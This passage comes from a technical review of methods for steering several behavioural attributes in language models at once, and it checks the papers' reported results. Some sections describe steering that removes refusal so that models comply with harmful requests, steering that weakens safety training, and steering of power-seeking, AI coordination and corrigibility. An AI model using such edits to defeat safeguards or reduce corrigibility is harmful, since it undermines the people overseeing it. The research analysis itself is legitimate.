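| Half projection above a cosine of 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

Two of these rows look wrong. Shrunken whitening cannot make overlapping vectors exactly orthogonal unless $\gamma$ is practically zero, and its results are identical to Löwdin's, so this experiment probably didn't test a softer method. The retention of −1.00 under Gram-Schmidt means a vector was exactly reversed. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the vectors, but Gram-Schmidt as defined above cannot reverse a vector, whatever the order. They used QR decomposition, and computer routines for it may flip a vector's sign,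 which is a more likely cause. The comparison therefore makes Gram-Schmidt look worse than it is.

Bhandari and colleagues prefer the half projection, which kept at least 85% of every trait's signal. But the geometry alone doesn't show whether a remaining cosine of 0.5 is acceptable, and even the exactly orthogonal vectors changed other traits when used for steering.

### What the subtraction discards

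Each of these methods removes some of what the vectors share. That improves the vectors if the shared part is an artefact of the data, but weakens steering if the model uses it to produce the behaviour.

Subtraction also makes a vector noisier. The estimation errors in $b$ point in thousands of directions, nearly all orthogonal to $a$, so subtracting $0.87a$ halves the vector's length but removes hardly any of the error. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 then doubles the error.

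The speech-model experiments in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* show both the benefit and the drawback. The main axis of the four emotion vectors accounted for more than 60% of their combined squared length. Kuli, the paper's author, kept all, half or none of each vector's component along that axis, and rescaled the vectors so that every edit had the same size. Each score is the probability that an emotion classifier gave to the intended emotion.

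| Shared component kept | Angry | Happy | Surprised | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.139 | 0.647 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.044 | 0.644 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.031 | 0.701 |

Removing half the shared component made angry speech angrier and lowered the probability of "happy" for the same clips from 0.334 to 0.162. Removing all of it left almost no anger. Surprise only got worse. Sadness barely changed, which makes sense because its vector contained little of the shared component. Full removal also pushed the cosine between "angry" and "happy" past zero, from 0.69 to −0.56, because removing an axis common to four vectors doesn't make each pair orthogonal.

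Something similar happens in text models. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) studies vectors made from activations over both the prompt and the answer. When the researchers projected out a component they associated with carrying out the behaviour, as opposed to having already produced it, steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), steering a model towards sycophancy raised the success rate of attacks on its safety training by 10.6 points. Removing an averaged safety-degrading direction reduced the increase to 4.7 points while preserving the sycophancy. The researchers had learned the safety-degrading directions from the side effect they wanted to remove, whereas Gram-Schmidt and Löwdin remove whatever two vectors share, whether or not it causes the side effect.

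### Setting a strength instead of adding one

Ogasawara and colleagues keep the original directions and change how far the activation moves along them. Their method gives each attribute a usable range, sets the activation's position instead of pushing it, and uses coordinates that keep the attributes from overwriting one another.

The range comes from a test of each vector alone. As the strength increases, the behavioural score usually rises for a while, then flattens or falls. For power-seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat, the score stopped falling below a strength of about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5. If $f(A)$ is the average logit difference at strength $A$, the researchers choose the interval from $A$ to $B$ that contains zero and has the lowest value of

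$$\frac{|f_{\min} - f(A)| + |f_{\max} - f(B)|}{2} + 0.1\left(1 - \frac{f(B) - f(A)}{B - A}\right)$$

The first term favours endpoints that reach the lowest and highest scores, and the second favours a steep rise between them. The researchers then relabel the ends of the interval as −1 and +1, so that for every attribute, a strength of +1 means roughly the most its vector can do.

Next comes the rule for setting a position. Write $m^+$ and $m^-$ for the average activations of the positive and negative examples, and $u$ for the steering vector scaled to length 1. The target for a strength $\alpha$ lies between the two averages, and the edit moves the activation along $u$ until it is level with that target:

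$$t(\alpha) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\, m^+ + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\, m^-, \qquad h' = h + \big(u \cdot (t(\alpha) - h)\big)\, u$$

If the positive examples average 3 along $u$, then at $\alpha = 1$ an activation at 2.5 moves by 0.5, and one at 0.5 moves by 2.5. Both end at 3, and repeating the edit changes nothing. This avoids a problem with CAA, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. But it also erases any differences between tokens along $u$, which the model may have been using. For single attributes, setting the component along $u$ worked about as well as adding a vector, although adding reached higher scores for a few.

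When the directions for two attributes overlap, setting the position along one also changes the position along the other. In the three-number example from earlier, the warmth direction was $w = (1, 0, 0)$, the sycophancy direction was $s = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation $h = (2, 1, 3)$ had a projection of 2 on each. Suppose a developer wants a warmth of 3 and a sycophancy of 1. If the developer sets warmth to 3 first, then setting sycophancy to 1 lowers warmth to 2.04. If the developer sets sycophancy first, then setting warmth to 3 raises sycophancy to 1.96. In both cases, the attribute set last reaches its target, and the other ends up close to its original value of 2.

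### One coordinate for each attribute

To remove this dependence on order, Ogasawara and colleagues describe the activation by how much of each steering vector it contains. Let the columns of $U$ be the steering vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$, none of which is a combination of the others. The columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the subspace they span, and $V = Q^T U$ expresses the steering vectors in that basis. The method then takes four steps for each activation:

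1. Compute $Q^T h$, the activation's position within the subspace, and set aside the remainder $r = h - QQ^T h$.
2. Convert that position into one coordinate per attribute, $z = f_U(h) = V^{-1} Q^T h$.
3. Change the coordinates to the desired values $z'$.
4. Rebuild the activation as $h' = r + QVz'$.

Since $QV = U$, the last step adds $z'_1$ units of $u_1$, $z'_2$ units of $u_2$ and so on to the remainder. In the example, both coordinates of $h$ are 1.25, because $1.25w + 1.25s = (2, 1, 0)$. The researchers also rescale each coordinate so that −1 and +1 correspond to the averages of the negative and positive examples, or to the ends of the steerable range.

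Changing one coordinate doesn't change the others, so a developer can set them in any order and get the same result. Ogasawara and colleagues call this an orthogonal space because $f_U$ maps each steering vector to its own axis, $f_U(u_j) = e_j$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. But the model processes $h'$, not $z$, and $h'$ still moves along the original, overlapping vectors.

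In the example, raising the warmth coordinate by 1 and lowering the sycophancy coordinate by 1 changes $h$ by $w - s$. Each coordinate changes by a full unit, but the projection on $w$ rises by only 0.4 and the projection on $s$ falls by only 0.4, because the two directions still overlap and the changes partly cancel.

Plain addition has the same separation of coordinates. Adding $\alpha$ to coordinate $j$ and rebuilding the activation gives

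$$r + U(z + \alpha e_j) = h + \alpha u_j$$

which is ordinary steering. The coordinates can therefore change the result only when a developer sets them to target values, since the size of the edit then depends on how much of every attribute the activation already contains.

Ogasawara and colleagues report different results for plain addition and an "orthogonal" version of it. This is puzzling because their only formal definition allows "an additive update" to a coordinate, which by the equation above gives the same edit as plain addition. In an appendix, they describe orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection on the other, which is Gram-Schmidt and would change the edit. They describe removing sycophancy from warmth, but if the two vectors overlap positively, this would reduce the combined edit's projection on warmth, whereas removing warmth from the sycophancy vector would increase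 it.

### Warmth without sycophancy

The puzzle matters for the method's motivating example, a model that is warm but not sycophantic. The table shows the percentages of multiple-choice items on which Llama 2 7B Chat preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy down | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth up | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
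| Both, orthogonal addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonal coordinates set to targets | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The orthogonal versions raised warmth from 30 to 42 or 43 without increasing sycophancy. Most of that gain appears with addition, where the published construction predicts none, so it is hard to attribute to the coordinates. The steered model is also much less warm than the unsteered one, which scores 61.5. Lowering sycophancy alone removed 35 points of warmth, and the warmth vector alone added only 4.5, too little to make up the loss.

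Hidden agreement in the warm examples is an unlikely cause. The researchers generated replies to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, keeping the content the same at each level, and used the coldest and warmest replies for steering. A model reviewed 503 cases where the correct reply contradicted the user and found no reply at any level that endorsed the user's false belief. However, the warmest replies tended to be longer than the coldest, so the warmth vector may partly encode length.

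Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that removing one shared direction cannot separate the model's representations of the two attributes. As evidence, they note that the average activations for sycophantic and cold answers stayed close together even after orthogonalisation. This fits poorly with the model's behaviour, because lowering sycophancy made the model colder. If sycophancy were close to coldness, lowering it should have made the model warmer.

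### Where the improvement comes from

A larger test covers five attributes: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, corrigibility and myopia. Ogasawara and colleagues held one attribute's strength fixed, varied another's from −2 to +2, and calculated the standard deviation of the first attribute's average logit difference. They repeated this at different fixed strengths and averaged the standard deviations. A lower value means the first attribute is less sensitive to changes in the second.

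| Measured attribute | Plain addition | Orthogonal coordinates | Ordinary setting, measured attribute first | Ordinary setting, measured attribute last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for cosines of 0.62 to 0.87 | 1.508 | 0.827 | 0.975 | 0.355 |
| Wealth-seeking, with myopia varied (cosine 0.028) | 0.571 | 0.223 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| Myopia, with wealth-seeking varied (cosine 0.028) | 0.316 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.097 |

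Orthogonal coordinates reduced sensitivity by 45% for the overlapping pairs. Setting positions without them achieved most of that reduction for the attribute set first and a much larger reduction for the one set last. One attribute in each pair has to be set first, so the fair comparison is with the average of the two orders. That average is 0.67, lower than the 0.827 with orthogonal coordinates. On this measure, the coordinates spread the interference evenly between the attributes but don't reduce its total.

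The almost orthogonal pair, wealth-seeking and myopia, supports the same conclusion. These directions have practically no overlap to remove, yet sensitivity fell by 61% and 68%, more than for the overlapping pairs, and it fell almost equally with or without orthogonal coordinates. Weaker steering may explain some of the drop for myopia, whose range also shrank, but it can't explain the drop for wealth-seeking, whose range grew.

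Low sensitivity is of little use if the attribute no longer responds to its own control. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore also measured how far an attribute's score could move as its strength went from −1 to +1, with the other attribute held at −1 or +1. They averaged the results over the overlapping pairs, with ten ordered pairs in the first test and six in the others.

| Test | Other attribute | Plain addition | Ordinary setting | Orthogonal coordinates |
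|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, logit difference | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| | +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3 8B, logit difference | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Free text, rated 0 to 10 by GPT-5-mini | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| | +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |

In Llama 2, setting positions roughly doubled the range. Orthogonal coordinates added nothing to the average range in one condition and 0.47 in the other, but they helped in the worst cases. With corrigibility held at −1, the range for coordination was 0.22 with ordinary position-setting and 1.54 with orthogonal coordinates. The range for power-seeking, however, fell from 4.65 to 3.27 with coordination held at −1.

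The advantage of orthogonal coordinates over plain addition didn't fully carry over to Qwen3 8B. When the other attribute was set to +1, addition had the largest range. For example, with power-seeking at +1, the range for coordination was 1.08 with addition and 0.02 with orthogonal coordinates.

Ogasawara and colleagues call the free-text ratings roughly similar to the multiple-choice results, but ordinary setting, which had done so well on answer letters, hardly changed the text. Setting worked there only in orthogonal coordinates, and even then it beat plain addition by only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10. The judge was told to ignore errors and unfinished answers, so these ratings don't show whether the text remained coherent. The free-text results make it unsafe to credit setting with nearly all the improvement, as one could from the multiple-choice results alone. They also make the improvement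 itself look small.

Ogasawara and colleagues ran one test with three attributes, partly to compare with MAT-Steer, a method that trains its steering vectors. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards less bias, less toxicity and more truthfulness, all at +1. The table gives the percentage of items on which the model preferred the desired answer.

| Steering | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
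| None | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain addition, original strengths | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Plain addition, steerable range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary setting | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Orthogonal coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Choosing a suitable range reversed much of the loss from addition, and setting positions raised the scores for all three attributes above those of the unsteered model. Orthogonal coordinates then lowered every score by 1 to 5.5 points. These differences are too small to show that the coordinates do harm, but they give no sign of a benefit. The test was also easy for overlapping vectors because the goal was to increase three desirable qualities at once, so any positive overlap would have helped. Making a model warm but unsycophantic instead requires raising one attribute while lowering the other.

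## Combining directions while preserving the activation's norm

Orthogonal steering vectors still make the activation longer, because each one adds length at every layer where it is added. Rotating the activation towards an attribute instead changes its direction but not its length. With several attributes, it is difficult to choose a single direction to rotate towards.

### Rotation for one attribute

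Most current models rescale the activation to a roughly standard norm just before each attention module and each MLP, so these modules respond mainly to its direction. For this reason, *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) treats steering as a rotation. The method edits the rescaled copy that enters the attention module or MLP and does not edit the residual stream directly. Each edit affects later layers only through that module's output, so the method repeats it in every block.

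Their main example is refusal. At two points in each block, they subtract the average activation for 512 harmless requests from the average for 416 harmful ones. This gives one candidate direction per point. The candidate most similar to the others becomes the first axis, $b_1$. The second axis, $b_2$, is the main axis of variation among the candidates after removing its projection on $b_1$. Together the axes span a plane $P$. If $h_P$ is the projection of the activation onto the plane, steering to an angle $\theta$ gives

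$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\, b_1 + \sin\theta\, b_2)$$

In the earlier three-number example, the activation was $(2, 1, 3)$, and the warmth and sycophancy directions both lay in the plane of the first two numbers. The part of the activation in that plane has length 2.24, so rotating it fully towards warmth gives $(2.24, 0, 3)$. This raises warmth from 2 to 2.24, the maximum that rotation in this plane can reach, whereas addition could raise it without limit. Sycophancy also falls from 2 to 1.34, even though the rotation was meant only to increase warmth.

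Vu and Nguyen show that addition followed by rescaling is also a rotation, of less than 180 degrees, in the plane containing the activation and the steering vector. As this equivalence predicts, rotation and carefully tuned addition in that plane made six models comply with harmful requests at identical rates, according to one of the two classifiers used. The practical advantage of rotation is that a developer tunes one angle between 0 and 360 degrees instead of an unbounded strength for each layer.

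The fixed plane also keeps the text more coherent. As the angle varied, the highest perplexity for Qwen 2.5 7B was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the plane that changes with each activation, compared with 2.6 without steering. Models with 3 billion parameters still often produced incoherent text and sometimes refused English prompts in Chinese. Vu and Nguyen suspect that other features share the plane in small models. Rotating only the tokens with a positive projection on the refusal direction made the text more stable.

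### ORBIT: one rotation for several attributes

Rotating separately for each attribute brings back interference, because a later rotation can undo an earlier one. ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues' method, instead makes a single rotation in a subspace that contains every attribute's plane. It needs contrasting examples but no training.

For attribute $k$, the first axis $b_k$ is the CAA vector scaled to length 1. The second is the main remaining axis of variation among the differences between positive and negative examples. ORBIT collects the axes for all $K$ attributes and uses singular value decomposition to compute an orthonormal basis $E$ for the subspace they span, which has at most $2K$ dimensions.

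During generation, ORBIT computes a gate for each attribute from the current token's activation:

$$g_k = \max(0, -h \cdot b_k)$$

A token with a positive projection on an attribute's direction has a gate of zero, while a token with a projection of −2 has a gate of 2. This assumes that zero separates tokens that show the attribute from tokens that don't. If even the negative examples had positive projections, the gate would always be zero.

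The gates then determine a target direction $t$, and ORBIT replaces everything the activation held in the subspace with a vector along $t$ of the same length:

$$t = \frac{\sum_k g_k b_k}{\left\|\sum_k g_k b_k\right\|}, \qquad h' = \|EE^T h\|\,t + (h - EE^T h)$$

ORBIT does not change the bracketed term, which is the part of the activation outside the subspace. If every gate is zero, ORBIT does not change the activation at all. A developer can suppress an attribute by reversing the sign of its direction.

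### What the rotation protects and what it overwrites

At layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B, the concise and expert directions had a cosine of −0.45. Suppose a token has a projection of −1 on each, so both gates equal 1, and the part of its activation in the joint subspace has length 3. The sum of the two directions has length $\sqrt{2 - 0.9} = 1.05$, and the target's cosine with each is

$$\frac{1 - 0.45}{1.05} = 0.52$$

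After the edit, both projections are $3 \times 0.52 = 1.57$. The token has moved to the desired side of both attributes, even though their directions partly oppose each other. But the edit also removed a component of length 2.32 that lay in the subspace at right angles to both directions, along with any useful information it encoded.

The orthonormal basis therefore preserves the part of the activation outside the joint subspace, but it does not make the attributes orthogonal to one another. The target is still a weighted sum of the original, overlapping directions, as in plain addition. If the directions were orthogonal, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with the target.

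When the gates are unequal, ORBIT can even reverse an attribute that the token already shows. If the token starts at −1 on concise and +1 on expert, only the concise gate opens, so the target is the concise direction itself. The edit raises concise to 3 and lowers expert from +1 to −1.35.

Strong positive overlap between two directions makes it hard to raise one attribute while lowering the other. Deng's empathy and accountability directions have a cosine of 0.87, so a target that raises empathy and lowers accountability with equal gates has a cosine of only 0.25 with each desired change. In plain addition, a developer could compensate by increasing the strengths. A rotation can't do this because the length of the part it turns is fixed.

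An edit confined to a subspace leaves another attribute completely unchanged only if that attribute's direction is orthogonal to the subspace. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to Angular Steering, which assumes that features are nearly orthogonal. They measure how far an edit moves the activation along other features, giving more weight to directions in which ordinary activations tend to be large. In Qwen 2.5 14B, larger shifts correlated with lower accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Stronger steering could cause both the larger shifts and the lower accuracy, so this doesn't establish that the shifts caused the errors.

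The objection is sound, but choosing the edit that minimises these shifts made little practical difference. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 52.1% of harmful requests on average after this edit, compared with 51.7% after an ordinary rotation straight towards the target. Its average accuracy on the benchmarks was 65.7% and 66.0%, respectively.

### How well ORBIT works

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on two benchmarks. ToneBank has 1,184 questions and five conversational tones. TraitFactory, which they built for these tests, has 1,077 questions and 13 personality traits. The main test used five of those traits, namely deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. The researchers steered Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards every combination of one, two or three attributes within each set of five. GPT-4o-mini rated each attribute from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100.

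An average rating can hide a method that raises one attribute a lot and lowers another. They therefore also report a geometric gain. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in attribute $k$'s score, then, leaving out a small constant added for numerical stability,

$$\text{geometric gain} = \pm\left(|\Delta_1| \times \dots \times |\Delta_K|\right)^{1/K}$$

The measure is positive only if every attribute improves. Gains of 4 and 1 give +2, while a gain of 4 and a loss of 1 give −2. Losing 0.1 on both attributes gives −0.1, so it oddly scores higher than gaining 4 and losing 1.

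The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The last column is the change in whichever attribute improved least under ORBIT.

| Benchmark | Attributes steered | Score, unsteered | Score, plain addition | Score, ORBIT | Geometric gain, plain addition | Geometric gain, ORBIT | Weakest attribute, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 | +2.52 | +2.76 | +2.89 |
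| | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | +0.44 | +0.81 | +0.29 |
| | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.99 |
| TraitFactory | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 | +2.30 | +4.36 | +2.67 |
| | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 | +0.49 | +2.32 | +0.93 |
| | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 | +0.11 | +0.99 | +0.24 |

ORBIT did better than addition in every row, and its coherence stayed between 87 and 91. The advantage was largest on the traits, where addition had little effect. ORBIT also scored higher with two and three traits when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescored the TraitFactory results for Qwen. The advantage was less secure on tones, since addition had slightly higher average scores with three tones in both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, although ORBIT's gains were more balanced.

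Geometric gain is an average, so it can be positive even when some attributes get worse. With three tones in Llama 3.2 3B, ORBIT's gain was +0.02, but the weakest tone fell by 0.99 points, the same drop as under addition. Ghasemi and colleagues nonetheless take ORBIT's positive gain in every setting as confirmation that all the attributes improved together.

The reported gains also don't match the formula. With one attribute, the geometric gain is the change in score, which for TraitFactory is 3.99 − 1.43 = 2.56, but the reported gain is 4.36. ORBIT's other single-attribute gains are too high by smaller amounts. Calculated from the average scores, the gain on TraitFactory declines more gently, from 2.56 points for one trait to 2.27 for two and 1.83 for three. On ToneBank, the gains are 2.31, 0.88 and 0.57.

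With a single rotation, some decline in the target's alignment with each attribute is expected as more attributes are added. If the gates are equal and the directions orthogonal, the target's cosine with each of $K$ attributes is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 1 for one attribute, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. Adding attributes also enlarges the subspace, so the rotation may act on more of the activation, but the attributes still share one target.

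Ghasemi and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B towards four and five tones at once. ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, compared with 4.64 and 4.58 for addition, and its coherence fell to 81.6 with all five. They report no unsteered scores for this test, but in the main test the unsteered model averaged 5.16 when the judge rated three tones at once. ORBIT may therefore not have improved on the unsteered model with four or five tones.

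### Most of the gain came from an added boost

A rotation can only turn the part of the activation that already lies in the subspace, and that part may be very small. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost. For each attribute, it takes the average difference between positive and negative examples, projects it onto the attribute's plane, multiplies it by the gate and a strength, and adds it after the rotation. The projection has no effect, because the average difference is the CAA vector, which already lies in the plane. The boost therefore just adds a gated and scaled CAA vector, which changes the norm that the rotation preserved.

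The main results include this boost. Ghasemi and colleagues varied its strength in Qwen 2.5 7B and averaged the results over all pairs of traits:

| Boost strength | Score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rotation only) | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 30.5 |

In the same test, plain addition at strength zero, which should leave the model unsteered, scored 2.13. Against that baseline, rotation raised the score by 0.30 points, and a boost of strength 1 raised it by another 1.08. Against the unsteered score of 1.66 from the main test, rotation raised the score by 0.77, still less than the boost did. Coherence collapsed at a strength of 2, so ORBIT avoids the danger of addition only while the boost is small.

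Rotation without the boost had small effects. Ghasemi and colleagues used it to try to make Llama 3 8B more helpful, more coherent and less verbose on 500 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated by people. On a scale from 0 to 4, verbosity fell from 2.71 to 2.50, coherence rose from 3.68 to 3.76 and helpfulness stayed at 3.47.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with several ways of combining separate rotations in the same planes. When steering Llama 3.2 3B towards empathy and sycophancy, ORBIT raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44. The best scores from separate rotations were 7.56 and 2.00. Ghasemi and colleagues credit the joint subspace, but the separate rotations had no boost. If ORBIT had its usual one, the boost could explain much of the difference. For concise and expert, the pair with opposing directions, ORBIT gained 0.63 and 0.19 points,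 while averaging separate rotations gained 0.38 and 0.19.

ORBIT can also raise one attribute while lowering another. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's casual tone score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered its expert tone score from 7.31 to 1.41, but coherence fell by 10 points. These changes are large, but a casual answer tends to sound less expert anyway. Warmth without sycophancy is a harder test because those two attributes tend to rise together.

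### GEMS: orthogonal directions at a fixed length

Deng's method, GEMS, does make the attribute directions orthogonal to one another, and it does so afresh for every token. It edits the output of attention before the model adds that output to the residual stream. Call this output $\Delta$ and its direction $u$. GEMS applies Gram-Schmidt to the attribute directions with $u$ as the starting vector, so the resulting directions $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are at right angles to $u$ as well as to one another. It then mixes $u$ with these new directions:

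$$\Delta' = \|\Delta\|\Big(w_0 u + \sum_k w_k e_k\Big), \qquad w_0^2 + \sum_k w_k^2 = 1$$

Because the directions are orthogonal and the squared weights sum to 1, the vector in brackets has norm 1, and $\Delta'$ has the same norm as $\Delta$. Deng gave empathy, accountability and minimalism weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. Their squares sum to 0.0224, which leaves $w_0 = 0.989$, so the edit rotates the attention output by less than 9 degrees.

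GEMS edits the attention output in 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B. The strength of the edit follows a bell-shaped curve, peaking at layer 14 and weakening towards both ends of the range. GEMS does not edit the MLP's output directly, but the MLP reads a residual stream that contains the edited attention output.

Deng first checked whether the model still worked. The table gives the instruction-tuned version's number of correct answers on 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and the base version's perplexity on 100 samples of Wikipedia text.

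| Version | Correct out of 50 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46 (92%) | 14.82 |
| GEMS with three directions | 49 (98%) | 15.15 |
| GEMS without orthogonalisation | 46 (92%) | 15.49 |
| GEMS without the envelope | 48 (96%) | 16.08 |
| GEMS on the whole layer's output | 2 (4%) | not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 (4%) | 25,173 |

Three extra correct answers out of 50 are not evidence that steering improved the model's mathematics. The collapse under plain addition is real, but addition had to use the same many-layer setup, which suits it poorly. Kang and colleagues got addition to work by using a suitable layer and strength for each vector.

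Deng concludes that a fixed norm and editing at the attention output are both necessary. However, no run removed only the norm constraint, since plain addition also lacked orthogonalisation and the envelope. Removing either of those alone did little harm, so the missing norm constraint is the most likely reason plain addition did worse.

Preserving the norm isn't sufficient, because the edit to the whole layer's output preserved it and still failed. Deng attributes this failure to the edit corrupting factual knowledge supplied by the MLP. The size of the edit may also matter. A whole layer's output includes the sum of everything earlier layers added, and its norm is usually much larger than that of one attention output, so rotating it by the same angle makes a much larger change.

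### What orthogonalisation adds once the norm is fixed

Removing orthogonalisation from GEMS cost three correct answers and raised perplexity by only 0.34, so these overlapping vectors didn't break the model while the norm was fixed. To look for subtler effects, Deng used 20 Wikipedia samples and measured how far steering had moved the activation along three orthogonal axes. The first was the empathy direction. The others were what remained of accountability and then minimalism after Gram-Schmidt. At layer 30, ten layers after the last edit, the movements were:

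| | Empathy | Rest of accountability | Rest of minimalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| With orthogonalisation | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Without orthogonalisation | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Deng reads this as evidence that the weaker directions merge into the shared part unless they are orthogonal. Without orthogonalisation, their own parts were smaller relative to the movement along the empathy axis. In absolute terms, though, minimalism's own part was slightly larger, and accountability's was only a fifth smaller. The main effect of orthogonalisation was to halve the movement along the empathy axis, to which all three vectors contribute when they overlap.

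Orthogonalisation also makes the edit smaller. With the same weights, the sum of the three orthogonal vectors has length 0.150, while the sum of the original vectors, which have cosines of about 0.8 with each other, has length 0.227. Deng found that activations at layer 17 departed from their unsteered direction 2.3 times as much without orthogonalisation, and attributed this to interference. But for small edits, the drop in cosine between steered and unsteered activations grows with the square of the edit's length, and $(0.227/0.150)^2$ is also 2.3. Size alone could therefore explain the result, and perhaps the small difference in perplexity. A fair test would compare edits of equal length.

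The evidence for an effect on the text is more tentative, because Deng judged the outputs by reading them and did not score how much of each attribute they contained. Asked to continue a chief executive's memo about a cancelled project, the model with full GEMS wrote an admission of missed deadlines and money spent on empty promises. Without orthogonalisation, it drifted into headings such as "Metaphysical Exploration". Deng saw similar drift in all four combinations of scenario and model version.

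One test did measure which words the model was likely to produce. For each direction, Deng found 50 tokens that became more likely when steering with it alone, then checked whether they also became more likely when steering with all three. They did on 78% of 50 prompts for accountability and 70% for minimalism, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors. The figure for empathy was 58%, which chance could explain, even though empathy had the largest weight and the directions were exactly orthogonal when GEMS added them.

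### Whether the norm should stay fixed

Rotation methods assume that an activation's direction carries the information about a behavioural attribute. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found support for this assumption in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while classifiers given only the norm did little better than chance.

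But keeping the norm fixed did not always give the lowest perplexity. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations at one layer to a chosen cosine with the attribute's direction, then multiplied their norm by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, the strongest setting, a factor of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Across the experiments, a modest increase in norm reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little effect on the attribute.

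They suggest that a strong rotation at a fixed length leaves too little room for everything else the activation has to represent. This fits the geometry, since at a cosine of 0.7 the part of the activation at right angles to the attribute has 71% of the original total length. Multiplying the activation by 1.2 raises that to 86%. GEMS tilts the attention output so slightly that the original direction keeps 99% of its length even at a fixed norm.

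Letting the norm grow somewhat is also safer at one layer than at many. Multiplying the residual stream's norm by 1.2 at each of 12 layers could make it almost nine times as large, which would bring back the problem these methods were meant to solve.

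## Training interventions that do not disturb each other

CAA, ORBIT and GEMS start from directions found separately for each attribute, and deal with interference only when combining them. A developer can instead train the edits to limit interference, without changing the language model's weights. MAT-Steer trains all its vectors together and penalises overlap between them. Sequential Adaptive Steering fits each vector on activations that the earlier vectors have moved. K-Steering computes a new direction for every activation instead of using fixed vectors.

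### MAT-Steer: a vector and a gate for each attribute

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each attribute $t$ a steering vector $\theta_t$ and a gate that sets how strongly to add it to a token's activation $h$:

$$G_t(h) = \text{sigmoid}(w_t \cdot h + b_t), \qquad f(h) = h + \sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t$$

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a user asks how immigration has harmed the job market, the word "harmed" presupposes an answer, so the gate for bias should open on that word and stay nearly shut on words like "the". ORBIT's gate always closes when the projection on the attribute's direction is positive, whereas in MAT-Steer, training sets both $w_t$ and the threshold. After the addition, MAT-Steer rescales the activation to its original norm. It edits one layer (layer 14 in Llama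 3.1 8B).

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{pos}} L_{\text{pos}} + \lambda_{\text{sparse}} L_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{\text{ortho}} L_{\text{ortho}}$$

The alignment term takes activations from examples of undesirable behaviour, edits them, and measures how far they still are from activations for desirable behaviour. CAA compares only the averages of the two groups. MAT-Steer compares their whole distributions, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It relies on a similarity score $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x - y\|^2 / 2s^2)$, which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. If $p$ stands for desirable activations and $n$ for edited undesirable ones, the discrepancy for one attribute is

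$$\text{mean}\,k(p, p') + \text{mean}\,k(n, n') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(p, n)$$

This is zero when the two groups have the same distribution. The examples don't have to come in pairs, so a developer can use a biased answer without writing an unbiased version of it.

Two terms restrain the gates:

$$L_{\text{pos}} = \sum_t \sum_{h\ \text{desirable}} G_t(h)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_t \sum_{h\ \text{undesirable}} |G_t(h)|$$

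The first keeps gates shut on activations that need no correction. The second encourages the use of only a few vectors on each remaining activation.

The last term penalises overlap:

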